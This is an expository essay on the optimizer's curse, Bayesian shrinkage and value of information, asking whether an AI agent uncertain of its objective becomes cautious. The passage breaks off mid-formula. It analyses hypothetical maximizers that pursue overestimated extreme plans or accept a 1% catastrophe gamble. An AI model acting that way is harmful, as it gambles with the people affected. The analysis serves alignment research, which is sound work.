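# Whether correcting for the optimizer's curse makes an expected-value maximizer cautious or information-seeking

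## The optimizer's curse and the hope that uncertainty brings caution

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. It affects anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest, such as a company choosing an investment, a charity choosing a programme, or an AI system choosing a plan. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proposed correcting for it by combining each estimate with prior beliefs, giving noisier estimates less weight.

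Some writers on AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want) hope that correcting for the optimizer's curse will do more than improve forecasts. If a system distrusts its unreliable estimates and is also unsure what its goal should be, it might avoid drastic and unfamiliar outcomes without anyone having to forbid them. But such a system still picks whatever has the highest expected value, which will sometimes mean investigating the unfamiliar outcome or simply trying it.

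### Three options worth nothing

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $100 has an expected value of $10. An expected-value maximizer is an agent that chooses the option or plan with the highest expected value.

In practice the agent has only an estimate of that average. Smith and Winkler define the "true value" as the figure an analysis would produce with unlimited time, money and computing power. They suggest that an estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study, while working out the true value would cost millions. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average out to zero over many repetitions.

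Their simplest case has three options, all with a true value of zero. The estimate of each is unbiased, and its error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates land between −1 and 1. The agent takes the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is 0.85 on average, so the agent expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The error comes from picking the maximum. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) compares this to the way a student's best grade out of several exams overstates the student's ability.

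With three equally good options, the average disappointment is 85% of the standard deviation of the estimates, whatever its size. It grows more and more slowly as options are added, reaching 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is around 2, according to a textbook passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.

The result doesn't depend on the bell curve either, and the proof is short. Call the option with the highest estimate $w$ and the option with the highest true value $b$, and write $\hat v$ for an estimate and $v$ for a true value. The estimate of $w$ is at least as high as the estimate of $b$, or $w$ would not have won. The true value of $w$ is at most that of $b$. So

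$$\hat v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b .$$

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and which option is truly best does not depend on the errors. The left-hand side, the agent's disappointment, therefore averages zero or more.

Equal options are the worst case, since even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values were separated by a fixed gap. Their 2006 disappointment figures for these unequal options were too low because of a mistake in the simulation, which they corrected in Smith and Winkler (2007). With a gap of one standard deviation, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and its average disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22). With a gap of three, it picks correctly 98% of the time and the disappointment falls to 0.07. So the curse fades as the options become easier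 to tell apart, but much more slowly than the 2006 figures indicated. It also weakens when the estimates share their errors, because a mistake that raises every estimate equally gives no option an advantage.

### Disappointment and bad choices

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the optimizer's decisions may be perfectly good, even if the results disappoint because the forecast was too high. A commenter under *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* adds that when options really differ, people who optimize still do better on average than people who don't, though less well than they expected.

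This stops being reassuring when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which shows that the curse can then make people predictably choose the wrong option. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, gives an example in which an agent estimates the value of ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the standard deviation is $100. On average, the highest estimate is about $12 among the good five and about $96 among the bad five. An agent that picks the action with the highest raw estimate chooses a bad one roughly nine times in ten.

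That example is why the curse worries people who think about powerful AI systems. Estimates are least reliable for extreme states, meaning states far from those the agent has evidence about. A maximizer that searches a very large number of plans and doesn't correct for the curse will tend to pick plans that lead to such states, because they have the largest overestimates.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes its beliefs about the options' values before it studies them, and a view of how accurate its estimates will be. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the prior on the estimates. The result is a posterior, which describes its beliefs afterwards. An option's posterior mean is its average value under the posterior, and its posterior spread is the standard deviation around that average. The agent ranks options by posterior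 mean.

The correction shrinks a noisy estimate toward the prior average, and shrinks it more when the estimate is less reliable (the formula is given with the calculation of rankings). An agent that knew in advance that options of this kind are worth about zero would treat an estimate of 0.85 as mostly luck. Smith and Winkler call their method "disciplined skepticism". A corrected agent is an expected-value maximizer that uses this method.

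Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean brings no systematic disappointment, provided the prior and the assumed error sizes are right. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the correction only produces new estimates with the same problem. But the original estimates are unbiased only in the sense that they are right on average for a given true value. An agent about to choose doesn't know the true values, so it needs a figure that is right on average given the estimates it has seen, which is the posterior mean. Ben-Haim asks where the prior and the error distribution are supposed to come from.

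### Agents that are unsure of their objective

So far the agent has known what it wants and has been unsure only how well each option achieves it. But when designers give an AI system a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or outcome, that rule may not capture what they meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) mentions a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more.

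That paper proposes that the robot treat the written reward function as evidence about the intended one. The robot then has objective uncertainty, meaning that it is unsure which reward function it ought to maximize and spreads probability over several candidates. Continuing work along these lines includes research on assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant pursue the same reward but the assistant lacks information that the person has. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a repeated version in which the assistant sees only the person's actions, and they give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for it.

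The agent's evidence about what people want comes from ordinary situations, where the candidate reward functions mostly agree because the agent has already dropped the ones that didn't fit. In an extreme state they may disagree wildly, and the hope is that an agent that notices the disagreement will keep away. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* becomes risk-averse in situations where the right answer is unclear. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, report that uncertainty between ethical theories can help curb the extreme behaviour that comes from committing to one of them. Arbital criticizes the same hope, that uncertainty will keep an AI away from regions it understands badly.

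This reasoning has a gap, because an expected-value maximizer ranks states by their average value. Disagreement among the candidate reward functions widens the spread of an extreme state's value but need not lower the average. The agent maximizes the mean reward, which is the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it considers possible. If it will never learn anything more about its objective, it behaves like an agent that is certain the mean reward is correct. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has written at length about objective uncertainty, grants in a comment under michaelcohen's *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (2023) that having a distribution over reward functions makes a difference only while there is still information to gain.

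So uncertainty by itself doesn't make the agent avoid anything. If an uncertain agent is cautious, something else must cause the caution, and Shah discussed with another writer what that might be.

### Dearnaley's argument and Shah's reply

Shah wrote a post on reward uncertainty, about what changes when an agent plans with a distribution over reward functions instead of its current best guess. Roger Dearnaley, who also writes on AI alignment, replied in a comment that a rational agent in this position would be cautious, and gave two main reasons.

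Dearnaley's first reason is that the agent's prior should treat unfamiliar states as probably bad and possibly catastrophic. Natural selection fitted people to the world, and people have since spent a long time arranging it to suit themselves. The present world is therefore far better for them than a random arrangement of matter would be, and a large change will very probably make it worse. The agent also knows little about what people would value in states far from familiar ones, and the people themselves may not know either. He accepts that an agent with this prior and too little experience might do nothing, or ask its makers to switch it off.

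Dearnaley's second reason is the optimizer's curse. Even among fairly familiar states, an agent that compares enough of them by average value will find the ones it has overestimated. If it acts on those averages, it will try one overestimated option after another, and each will turn out worse than expected. That may be tolerable when the agent is bringing someone a new flavour of coffee, but not when one of the options could end in human extinction. Dearnaley therefore wants the agent to rank options by a cautious lower bound on their value and look for safe ways to learn more. For example, it could ask whether the person likes mocha before buying one. Before moving people to Mars, it should investigate whether they would be happy there as well as whether the rockets work.

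Shah liked the idea about the prior and said it had motivated his own research on inferring human preferences from the state of the world. He thought Dearnaley was probably conflating three mechanisms in the rest of the argument.

- Correction for the curse means lowering estimates to allow for the error that selection introduces. A diner who picks a restaurant for its perfect score from four reviews should expect a somewhat worse meal than the score suggests. Shah notes that the correction changes what the agent does only if the size of the overestimate differs between actions.
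- Value of information is the rise in expected value from learning something before choosing. A house buyer pays for a survey because a bad report would change the decision. Shah's point is that nobody has to program this in, since an agent that maximizes expected value under objective uncertainty will already want to learn about its objective.
- Risk aversion means preferring a safer option to one of equal or somewhat higher expected value because its outcomes vary less. A saver takes a guaranteed 3% over shares that would probably earn more. Designers have to add this on purpose. Shah suspects that in principle they shouldn't need to, though they might want it as a safety margin.

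Dearnaley largely agreed, and replied that a sufficiently rational agent should already think in all these ways. He expanded his comment into a post, *Breaking the Optimizer's Curse* (2023), which also criticizes the habit of modelling such agents as gamblers who learn about slot machines only by pulling the levers.

Shah's separation seems right, and an example from Dearnaley's post helps show why, once its arithmetic is corrected. Option A is almost certainly worth 1. Option B is probably very good, but the agent gives a 1% chance to a hypothesis on which it is lethal, with a value of minus one billion. Dearnaley values the good outcome at 10,000,002 and gives the average as about 2. Those figures actually average about −100,000, so any maximizer would refuse B. To get the average he intended, the good outcome has to be worth about 10.1 million.

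With that change, suppose an agent has already corrected for the curse and its posterior probability of disaster is 1%. It picks B, because B's expected value is 2 and the alternative's is 1. The correction doesn't require it to give the chance of disaster any weight beyond what it already has in the average. Dearnaley objects that a shift of about one part in a billion in that probability would reverse the ranking. That is true, and it is a good reason to distrust the estimate, but B still has the higher expected value for an agent that has to choose now and can't improve the estimate.

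Suppose an easy and safe test would reveal whether B is lethal. The same agent runs the test first, because it can then take B when B is good and A when it isn't, which is worth about 10 million on average. Without the test it would still take the gamble, because it has no aversion to risk, even though its testing looks prudent. Dearnaley partly concedes this, writing that if the 1% were pure chance rather than ignorance, there would be nothing to investigate, and the agent could only take the gamble or leave it. A sufficiently risk-averse agent would decline the gamble whether or not a test was available.

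The caution in Dearnaley's account therefore comes mostly from things other than the correction. Some comes from the pessimistic prior, because shrinkage pulls every unreliable estimate toward it. Some comes from the lower bound, which goes beyond maximizing expected value. The safe investigation comes from the value of information, which depends on what the agent can find out and what it must give up to do so. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes an agent that is uncertain about its reward as balancing the reward it can get now, what it can learn, and its ability to serve other possible objectives later. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar calculation to decide whether to ask a user a question before acting.

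### The question, and the order of work

How an expected-value maximizer behaves if it only corrects for the optimizer's curse varies from case to case, and so does what the value of information and risk aversion add. The steps for working this out are the same in each case, and they depend on one another.

The correction comes first, because it supplies the posterior means and shows whether the ranking changes. One can then estimate the value of the information by comparing the best choice available now with the best choice after learning more. That value depends on whether the agent would learn about an option by trying it, which means taking the option, or by testing it without committing to it. It therefore also matters whether the agent could undo a mistake and, when the information comes from people, how long the agent will keep needing them.

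All these calculations depend on the prior, so it needs checking before anyone relies on the results. Designers can then decide whether to add risk aversion, or pessimism, which ranks options by a low or worst-case estimate of their value. The last step is to test what a trained system does. Shah's main reservation about Dearnaley's comment was that even if researchers knew how an agent ought to reason, they would not know how to build one, particularly out of neural networks, that reasons that way efficiently.

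## Computing the correction and what it changes in the ranking

To correct an estimate, the agent needs three numbers besides the estimate itself. Two describe the prior: its average $m$ and its variance $\tau^2$ (a variance is the square of a standard deviation). The third is the noise variance $\sigma^2$, which measures how widely estimates of this kind scatter around the true value. If the prior and the errors both follow normal distributions, or bell curves, Bayes' rule turns a raw estimate $\hat v$ into a posterior mean $\bar v$ and a posterior variance $s^2$:

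$$\bar v = m + k(\hat v - m), \qquad k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{\tau^2\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The agent starts at the prior average and moves a fraction $k$ of the way toward the estimate. This fraction is 1 when the estimate has no noise and falls toward 0 as the noise grows. In this model, the posterior spread $s$ doesn't depend on how high or low the estimate is.

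An agent is choosing between two options. Option A is worth exactly 1, and the agent knows this. Option B has a raw estimate of 2, with a noise variance of 48 (a standard deviation of almost 7). The agent's prior for options like B has a mean of 0 and a variance of 16. The weight on the estimate is therefore $16/(16+48) = 0.25$, which gives B a posterior mean of 0.5 and a posterior variance of 12 (a standard deviation of 3.46).

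An agent that ranks options by their raw estimates picks B, because 2 is more than 1. An agent that corrects the estimates picks A, because the correction lowers B's estimate to 0.5. It still gives B about a 44% chance of being the better option, and it would switch to B if its raw estimate were above 4.

### Why the disappointment disappears

An agent makes the same choice every time it sees a particular set of estimates, because the choice depends only on the estimates. The posterior mean of the chosen option is, by definition, its average true value across all the occasions on which the agent would see those estimates. So the agent gets on average what it expected, and since this is true for every set of estimates, it is true overall.

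*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that works through Smith and Winkler's paper, puts the argument in one line. Write $c$ for the option with the highest posterior mean:

$$E[v_c - \bar v_c] = E\big[\,E[v_c \mid \hat v] - \bar v_c\,\big] = 0 .$$

The same step answers a question that, according to the post, Smith and Winkler don't address explicitly, which is whether the corrected agent also makes better choices. If $w$ is the option with the highest raw estimate, then

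$$E[v_c] - E[v_w] = E[\bar v_c - \bar v_w] \ge 0,$$

because no option has a higher posterior mean than $c$. On average the corrected choice is at least as good as the raw one, and it is strictly better if the two rankings sometimes pick options with different posterior means.

Options A and B show how large the two benefits are. Suppose the agent chooses many times between A and a new option B, whose true value is drawn from the prior each time and whose estimate is as noisy as before.

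| | Raw ranking | Corrected ranking |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent takes B | 45% | 31% |
| What it expects from B when it takes it | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| What it gets from B when it takes it | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Average result over all choices, including A | 1.34 | 1.40 |

The correction improves the forecast greatly but the choices only a little. This agrees with Gelman's remark that the curse is mainly about over-optimistic forecasts, at least in a case like this one, where only one option is noisy. An agent that always took A would get 1, so even the raw ranking does better than never taking B. The corrected agent still takes B in nearly a third of the choices.

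The proof assumes that true values vary as widely as the prior implies. This matters when the prior is extremely wide, because $k$ is then close to 1 and the corrected ranking is practically the raw ranking, which suffers from the curse. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains why the guarantee still holds in this case. If true values do vary that widely, the options usually lie so far apart that noise seldom changes which one wins. The curse then fades, as it did in Smith and Winkler's corrected simulation when the gaps between options grew. An agent that adopts a wide prior out of ignorance, when the true values lie close together, still suffers part of the curse.

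If the agent knows the prior and the noise, and the options' values and errors are independent, it also doesn't need to subtract anything extra for B having ranked first, however many rivals B had. The formula doesn't include the number of rivals, so B's posterior mean is 0.5 whether the agent compared it with one alternative or a million. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) explains when this holds (the winner's curse is an older name for the same kind of selection effect). If a company tests many different changes to its products, launches the ones that look good and wants to know how much those are worth, the ordinary posterior needs no further adjustment, but it does need one if the company tests a single change repeatedly and keeps only the tests that passed.

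An AI system can easily end up in the second situation. If a planner simulates one plan a hundred times and keeps only the best run, its estimate is biased upward, and the formula above doesn't correct that. The planner has to use all the runs or work out how much keeping the best one inflated the estimate.

### When the order changes

If every option has the same prior and noise variance, then $k$ and $m$ are the same for all of them, and a higher raw estimate always gives a higher posterior mean. With B's prior and noise, raw estimates of 6, 2 and −1 become 1.5, 0.5 and −0.25. The agent now expects much less but picks the same option as before. This is the arithmetic behind Shah's point that the correction affects behaviour only if the size of the overestimate differs between actions.

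A and B changed places because the agent knows A's value exactly and B's only roughly. A similar difference in precision helps the agent in the Arbital example, where five actions are worth \$10 and have estimates with little noise, and five are worth −\$20 and have very noisy estimates. The ten true values have a mean of −\$5 and a standard deviation of \$15. If the agent used a normal prior with that mean and standard deviation, it would shrink a \$12 estimate for one of the good actions only slightly, to \$11.70, but a \$96 estimate for one of the bad actions to about −\$2.80. The agent would then choose a good action where it would usually have chosen a bad one, even though it has no aversion to risk.

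Corrections can also differ because some plans include choices the agent will make later. Gelman describes the curse inside a decision tree, which is a diagram of such a plan. Someone who evaluates the tree usually assumes that the agent will take the branch with the higher estimate at each later choice, and counts that estimate toward the value of the whole plan. This makes the plan look too good even if nobody has compared it with another plan. A plan with many uncertain choices along the way will tend to be overestimated more than a simple one, so an agent that corrects only its final comparison may still get the order wrong. In 2007, Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu proposed two remedies: a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the prior from the options themselves, and the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from a fitted model to estimate the bias.

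Whether the correction makes the agent look cautious depends on the numbers that go into it. In the following table, one feature of B changes at a time while A stays at 1.

| Change to B | Prior average | Prior variance | Noise variance | Raw estimate | Weight $k$ | Posterior mean | Posterior spread | Corrected choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16 | 48 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.46 | A |
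| Less noise | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 1.79 | B |
| Higher prior average | 3 | 16 | 48 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 3.46 | B |
| Wider prior | 0 | 144 | 48 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 6.00 | B |
| Higher estimate | 0 | 16 | 48 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 3.46 | Tie |

With less noise, the agent trusts the estimate more and picks B. Most people would expect this from a method for dealing with unreliable estimates.

With a prior average of 3, the correction raises B's estimate from 2 to 2.75, because the agent has reason to think that options like B are usually good and that the estimate is probably too low. This can lead the agent to choose the more uncertain option. If A were worth 2.5, the agent would choose A using the raw estimates and B using the corrected ones. More noise would strengthen the effect, and a noise variance of 240 would give B a posterior mean of 2.94. Shrinkage moves estimates toward the prior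 average, so it lowers the value of an unreliable option only when its estimate is above that average. This is usually true of the winner of a large comparison, but not of every option.

A wider prior is the strongest counterexample to the idea that uncertainty produces caution. Here the agent knows less about what options like B are worth, so its prior has a standard deviation of 12 instead of 4, with the same mean of 0. It therefore gives the rough estimate more weight. It ends up more uncertain about B than the original agent was, but it picks B where the original agent picked A.

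In the last row, A and B have equal posterior means, so the corrected agent is indifferent between them even though A is certain and B has a spread of 3.46. If B's raw estimate were 4.1, the agent would choose B. It would still choose B if B's spread were a hundred times larger, as long as its posterior mean stayed just above 1. To make the agent prefer A in such cases, a designer has to penalize spread directly, which is a separate change to the decision rule. The spread also matters if the agent can learn more about B before choosing, since B might turn out to be far better than A.

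So a corrected agent avoids an extreme state because its prior average for such states is low compared with what it can get elsewhere. Large error bars alone will not make the agent avoid these states, so a designer who wants that behaviour has to justify the low average.

### Shrinkage in applied work

Companies that run many experiments can estimate the prior from past results and then check whether shrinkage helps. Mudd and colleagues used 167 experiments that Meta had run twice to compare predictions from the first run with the outcome of the second. They tried three methods. The first used the raw result as the prediction, and the second used the formula above with one prior variance for all the experiments. The third, which they call hybrid shrinkage, multiplies that variance by a factor specific to each experiment. The factor is larger when a result is far from the prior average, so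 the method shrinks surprising results by a smaller proportion.

The average error was 0.00128 for the raw results, 0.00112 with ordinary shrinkage (about 12% lower) and 0.00101 with the hybrid method (about 21% lower). These are small fractions of a per cent, because the quantity being estimated was the ratio of average outcomes with and without the change. About 91% of outcomes fell within the 90% intervals, and the raw method did equally well on that measure. In simulations, ordinary shrinkage did best when its prior was right, while the hybrid method did better when the prior was wrong.

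This is decent evidence that shrinkage improves forecasts when there are plenty of similar past cases. It is weaker evidence that shrinkage changes choices, because the comparison measured accuracy, not how often Meta would have launched something different. An agent considering a truly novel plan also has no replicated plans from which to estimate a prior.

An agent can remove the disappointment without a prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes an agent with two independent, unbiased estimates of each option. It chooses with the first estimate and uses the second as its forecast for the chosen option. The second estimate's errors did not influence the choice, so the forecast is right on average. Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, applies the same idea to the estimates an agent uses to learn the value of its actions. Splitting the evidence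 corrects only the forecast. The agent still ranks options by a raw estimate, which is noisier than one based on all the evidence, so it can still favour the least reliable options.

The method also depends on the second estimate being unbiased, and in practice it often isn't. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that fitted a model to data, used it to find a better policy and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 used a model to estimate the improvement, and 35 used the same model that had picked the policy. An AI system that searches for plans inside a learned model of the world and then scores the winner in that model does the same thing.

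Bastani and colleagues tested how much this could matter by simulating a programme that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment. In the simulation, no assignment could do better than a random one, yet the standard method reported gains of around 60%, similar to the gains of 22% to 75% in published work on refugee matching. The method can therefore report gains this large when none are possible, though this doesn't prove that the published gains are false. One of the teams behind that work has begun to re-estimate its results by a safer method, and Bastani and colleagues call the preliminary figures promising.

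They also show, with a small theoretical example, that fitting separate models to two halves of the data doesn't solve the problem. Modern models use regularization, a form of shrinkage that typically pulls their coefficients toward zero to stop them from fitting noise. This leaves a bias that may be tiny on the historical data and large under a new policy. The agent in the running example shrinks the value of each option directly. Shrinking the coefficients of a model used to calculate those values is different, and can leave the best-looking option as overestimated as before.

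### Uncertainty about the objective

B's value could also be uncertain because the agent doesn't know how much it ought to want what B would lead to, even if it knows exactly what that is. Suppose the agent considers two reward functions equally likely. B is worth 3.96 under one and −2.96 under the other, while A is worth 1 under both. B's average is again 0.5 and its spread is again 3.46. The agent picks A, just as it did when the uncertainty was about the facts.

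The general result follows from the linearity of averages. Let the agent consider reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. For any plan $\pi$ whose results don't depend on which reward function is the right one,

$$\sum_i p_i\, E[R_i \mid \pi] \;=\; E\Big[\sum_i p_i R_i \;\Big|\; \pi\Big].$$

The left-hand side is the plan's expected value for an agent that is unsure of its objective. The right-hand side is the plan's expected value for an agent that is certain that the mean reward is its objective. Since the two are equal for every such plan, both agents rank the plans in the same order. (The candidates need a common scale for this to make sense, because doubling all the rewards in one of them changes the mean.)

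The agent's choice depends only on the average of the candidates' values, not on how much they disagree. If they assigned B values of 100.5 and −99.5, the average would still be 0.5 and the agent would still take A. If they assigned it 102 and −99, the average would be 1.5 and the agent would take B, even though it believes there is a 50% chance that B is terrible by the correct standard.

The condition on $\pi$ fails for plans that involve learning about the reward function. The results of a plan such as "ask the person which they prefer, then do it" depend on which reward function is right, because the person's answer does. The equation doesn't apply to such plans, so an uncertain agent can behave differently from one that is certain of the mean reward, but only if it expects to learn something.

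Michael Cohen, who posts as michaelcohen, made this argument in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*. He measures the agent's uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when the agent spreads its probability over more candidates, and points out that however high it is, an agent that expects to learn nothing acts on the mean reward. Cohen thinks that what people have in mind when they appeal to uncertainty is really expected information gain. He defines this as

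$$E\big[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{t+m}\,\|\,p_t)\,\big],$$

where $p_t$ is the agent's distribution over utility functions now and $p_{t+m}$ is its distribution $m$ steps later. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how poorly one distribution approximates another, so the formula gives roughly how far the agent expects its present beliefs to be from its later ones.

One commenter on Cohen's post doubted that uncertainty alone makes an agent conservative, and suggested that an uncertain agent would act conservatively only if it had a deeper utility function that put great weight on discovering the one it was uncertain about. Another commenter replied that the agent doesn't need a deeper function. It can imagine that someone has drawn a utility function at random from its prior and will score it by that function. Learning which function was drawn would help it score well, so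 it has a reason to learn as long as some observation would be informative.

Shah's reply was partly about terminology: he talks about utility uncertainty because that describes the change a programmer makes, replacing a single known reward function with a distribution over several. Cohen's distinction still matters for safety, because the agent can run out of information to gain. He says that the information an agent expects to gain while following its own policy goes to zero "pretty fast", and cites a theorem. Shah pointed out that the theorem describes only the limit, not the rate. Cohen answered that he believed the expected gains over all time have a finite sum, which would make the gain at time $t$ shrink faster than $1/t$. That doesn't quite follow, since a finite sum allows occasional larger gains later. But if the sum is finite, the total gain still to come does shrink to zero, and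 so does any caution that depended on the prospect of learning.

Cohen accepts that the designers would have to make sure the agent had a good grasp of the true utility function before it stopped learning much, and he suggests that this might mean being able to identify the best policy. Shah thought that requirement was too strict. A household robot doesn't need to find the best possible cleaning schedule, as long as it cleans the house fairly regularly.

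Shah was more worried about how the agent interprets its evidence. With options A and B, the noise variance of 48 describes something real, and people can check such a figure by repeating the study or by comparing old estimates with what happened afterwards, as Mudd and colleagues did. An agent that learns its objective needs a corresponding figure, the probability that it would see a given observation if a given utility function were the right one. Shah called this likelihood arbitrary and "not a fact about the world". The designers have to choose it, and they cannot later measure the true utility to check their choice. Cohen agreed that the choice is arbitrary but was not convinced that the difficulty is prohibitive.

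Expected information gain is also an imperfect predictor of behaviour, because an agent has reason to seek only information that could change which option it picks. An agent might expect to learn a great deal about which utility function is correct, but if all the likely ones rank A above B, it would still choose A. In other cases, a single observation that barely alters the distribution could move B's posterior mean from just below 1 to just above it and so change the choice.

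## Calculating what information is worth to the corrected agent

The corrected agent turned down option B because B's posterior mean is 0.5 and option A is certainly worth 1. But B's posterior spread is 3.46, so the agent still gives B a 44% chance of being better. If the agent could learn B's exact value before choosing, it could take B when B was worth more than 1 and A otherwise. So even though it rejects B, the agent may be willing to give up a good deal to learn B's value, and the value of information measures how much.

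### The expected maximum and the maximum expectation

Write $v_j$ for the true value of option $j$. An agent that chooses now takes the option with the highest posterior mean and expects $\max_j E[v_j]$. An agent that will know all the true values before it chooses can take whichever is highest, so it expects $E[\max_j v_j]$. The value of perfect information is the difference:

$$\mathrm{VPI} = E\big[\max_j v_j\big] - \max_j E[v_j].$$

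It is never negative. Let $c$ be the option the agent would choose now. Whatever the true values turn out to be, the highest of them is at least $v_c$, and averaging both sides gives

$$E\big[\max_j v_j\big] \;\ge\; E[v_c] = \max_j E[v_j].$$

An informed agent can always choose what it would have chosen without the information. The difference is zero only if the agent is already certain that no option beats $c$. If a test gives only partial information, the posterior means after the test replace the true values in the first term. The same proof works because each option's posterior mean equals, on average, its current mean.

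Ronald Howard set out this way of pricing information in *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984). He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity for a fee. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or how low its rivals will bid. Its cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2, with every value in each range equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96.

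Learning its own cost would add only 1/96 to that profit. Learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling the profit, even though the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs. Howard explains that the company can use the rival bid to control whether it wins, while knowing its cost only keeps it out of contracts that would lose money. So the size of an uncertainty is a poor guide to the value of resolving it. Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values.

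The value of a clairvoyant's answer is an upper limit on the value of any real study of the same quantity. If perfect information about B is worth 1.15, an agent should never pay 2 for a report on it.

The inequality in the proof also lies behind the optimizer's curse. With three options that are all worth zero, the highest raw estimate averages 0.85. An agent that trusted raw estimates would conclude that getting them was worth 0.85, when they were worth nothing. A corrected agent that knew beforehand that such options are worth zero would not change its posterior means, so it would value the estimates at zero. An agent therefore has to make the correction before calculating what information is worth, because the gain from picking a maximum is real among posterior means but can be an illusion among raw estimates.

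### Good's theorem and the agent that doubts itself

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved the general result that someone who makes a free observation before choosing can expect to do at least as well as someone who chooses at once. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A person betting on a horse may be able to calculate one probability from a little evidence and another from a lot. On one theory of probability, each figure is correct relative to its own evidence, so why should the bettor prefer the second? Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had already published a related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had left a proof in a note later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

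The theorem has three conditions. The information must be free, meaning that getting it costs nothing and leaves the agent with the same options at the same values. The agent must update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the option with the highest expected utility (for the agents considered here, utility is the same as value). Good pointed out that the theorem also covers evidence an agent already has, because consulting its own records is an observation too.

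Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses that seem equally likely to win. A bet on either pays \$1 if it wins and loses \$2 otherwise, so the best choice is not to bet. But one horse has a three-in-four chance of winning in the rain, and the other has the same chance in sunshine. Someone who hears an accurate weather report first can bet on the likelier winner and expect to make 25 cents. If the same choice would be best whatever the report, hearing it is worth nothing. The theorem is only about averages, so a particular report can still mislead.

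Neth's main point is that Good's proof assumes more than correct updating. The agent also has to be certain that it will update correctly. Neth describes Ann, who can bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias. After seeing the first toss, she ought to give the same result a probability of 2/3 on the second. She could then take a bet that wins or loses \$1, with an expected gain of a third of a dollar. But she thinks she might overreact to the first toss, become about 90% confident, and take a bet that wins \$2 or loses \$10. By her present lights that bet has an expected value of −\$2. (At exactly 90% the two bets tie, so her confidence has to rise slightly above Neth's figure.) If she gives overreaction a probability of $\varepsilon$, seeing the first toss is worth

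$$\tfrac13(1-\varepsilon) - 2\varepsilon,$$

which is negative when $\varepsilon$ is above 1/7. Ann should then refuse to look, although looking is free and she maximizes expected value.

The problem extends beyond one bet. Neth proves that for any agent that gives some probability to updating incorrectly, there is a possible decision in which free information has negative value, provided that the agent's errors are unrelated to which option is best. Under the same assumption, such doubts can lower the value of information but never raise it. Neth uses the result to explain why a sensible person might decline a medical test or avoid checking share prices every day, and notes that AI agents can malfunction too.

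The exception matters less for B than it might seem. Suppose the agent fears that it would misread the clairvoyant's answer and always take the less valuable option. That would leave it 1.65 worse off on average than taking A, while using the answer correctly would leave it 1.15 better off. It should still listen unless it puts the chance of such a misreading above about 41%. Self-doubt is more likely to stop an agent from seeking information that was worth little to begin with.

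Good's theorem also applies only to the agent's own learning. As Neth mentions, Good showed in 1974 that the argument fails when one person decides whether someone else should learn more before choosing.

### The price of information about B

With one known option and one uncertain option whose value follows a bell curve, the value of perfect information has a short formula. Let A be worth $a$, and let B have posterior mean $b$ and posterior spread $s$. Suppose that $b$ is below $a$, and write $d = a - b$ for the gap. Without information the agent takes A. With it, the agent switches to B when B is worth more than $a$, and gains the difference. The value of perfect information is the average of that gain, counted as zero when the agent doesn't switch:

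$$\mathrm{VPI} = E\big[\max(v_B - a,\,0)\big].$$

Measuring B's value in spreads above its mean, $z = (v_B - b)/s$, turns this into

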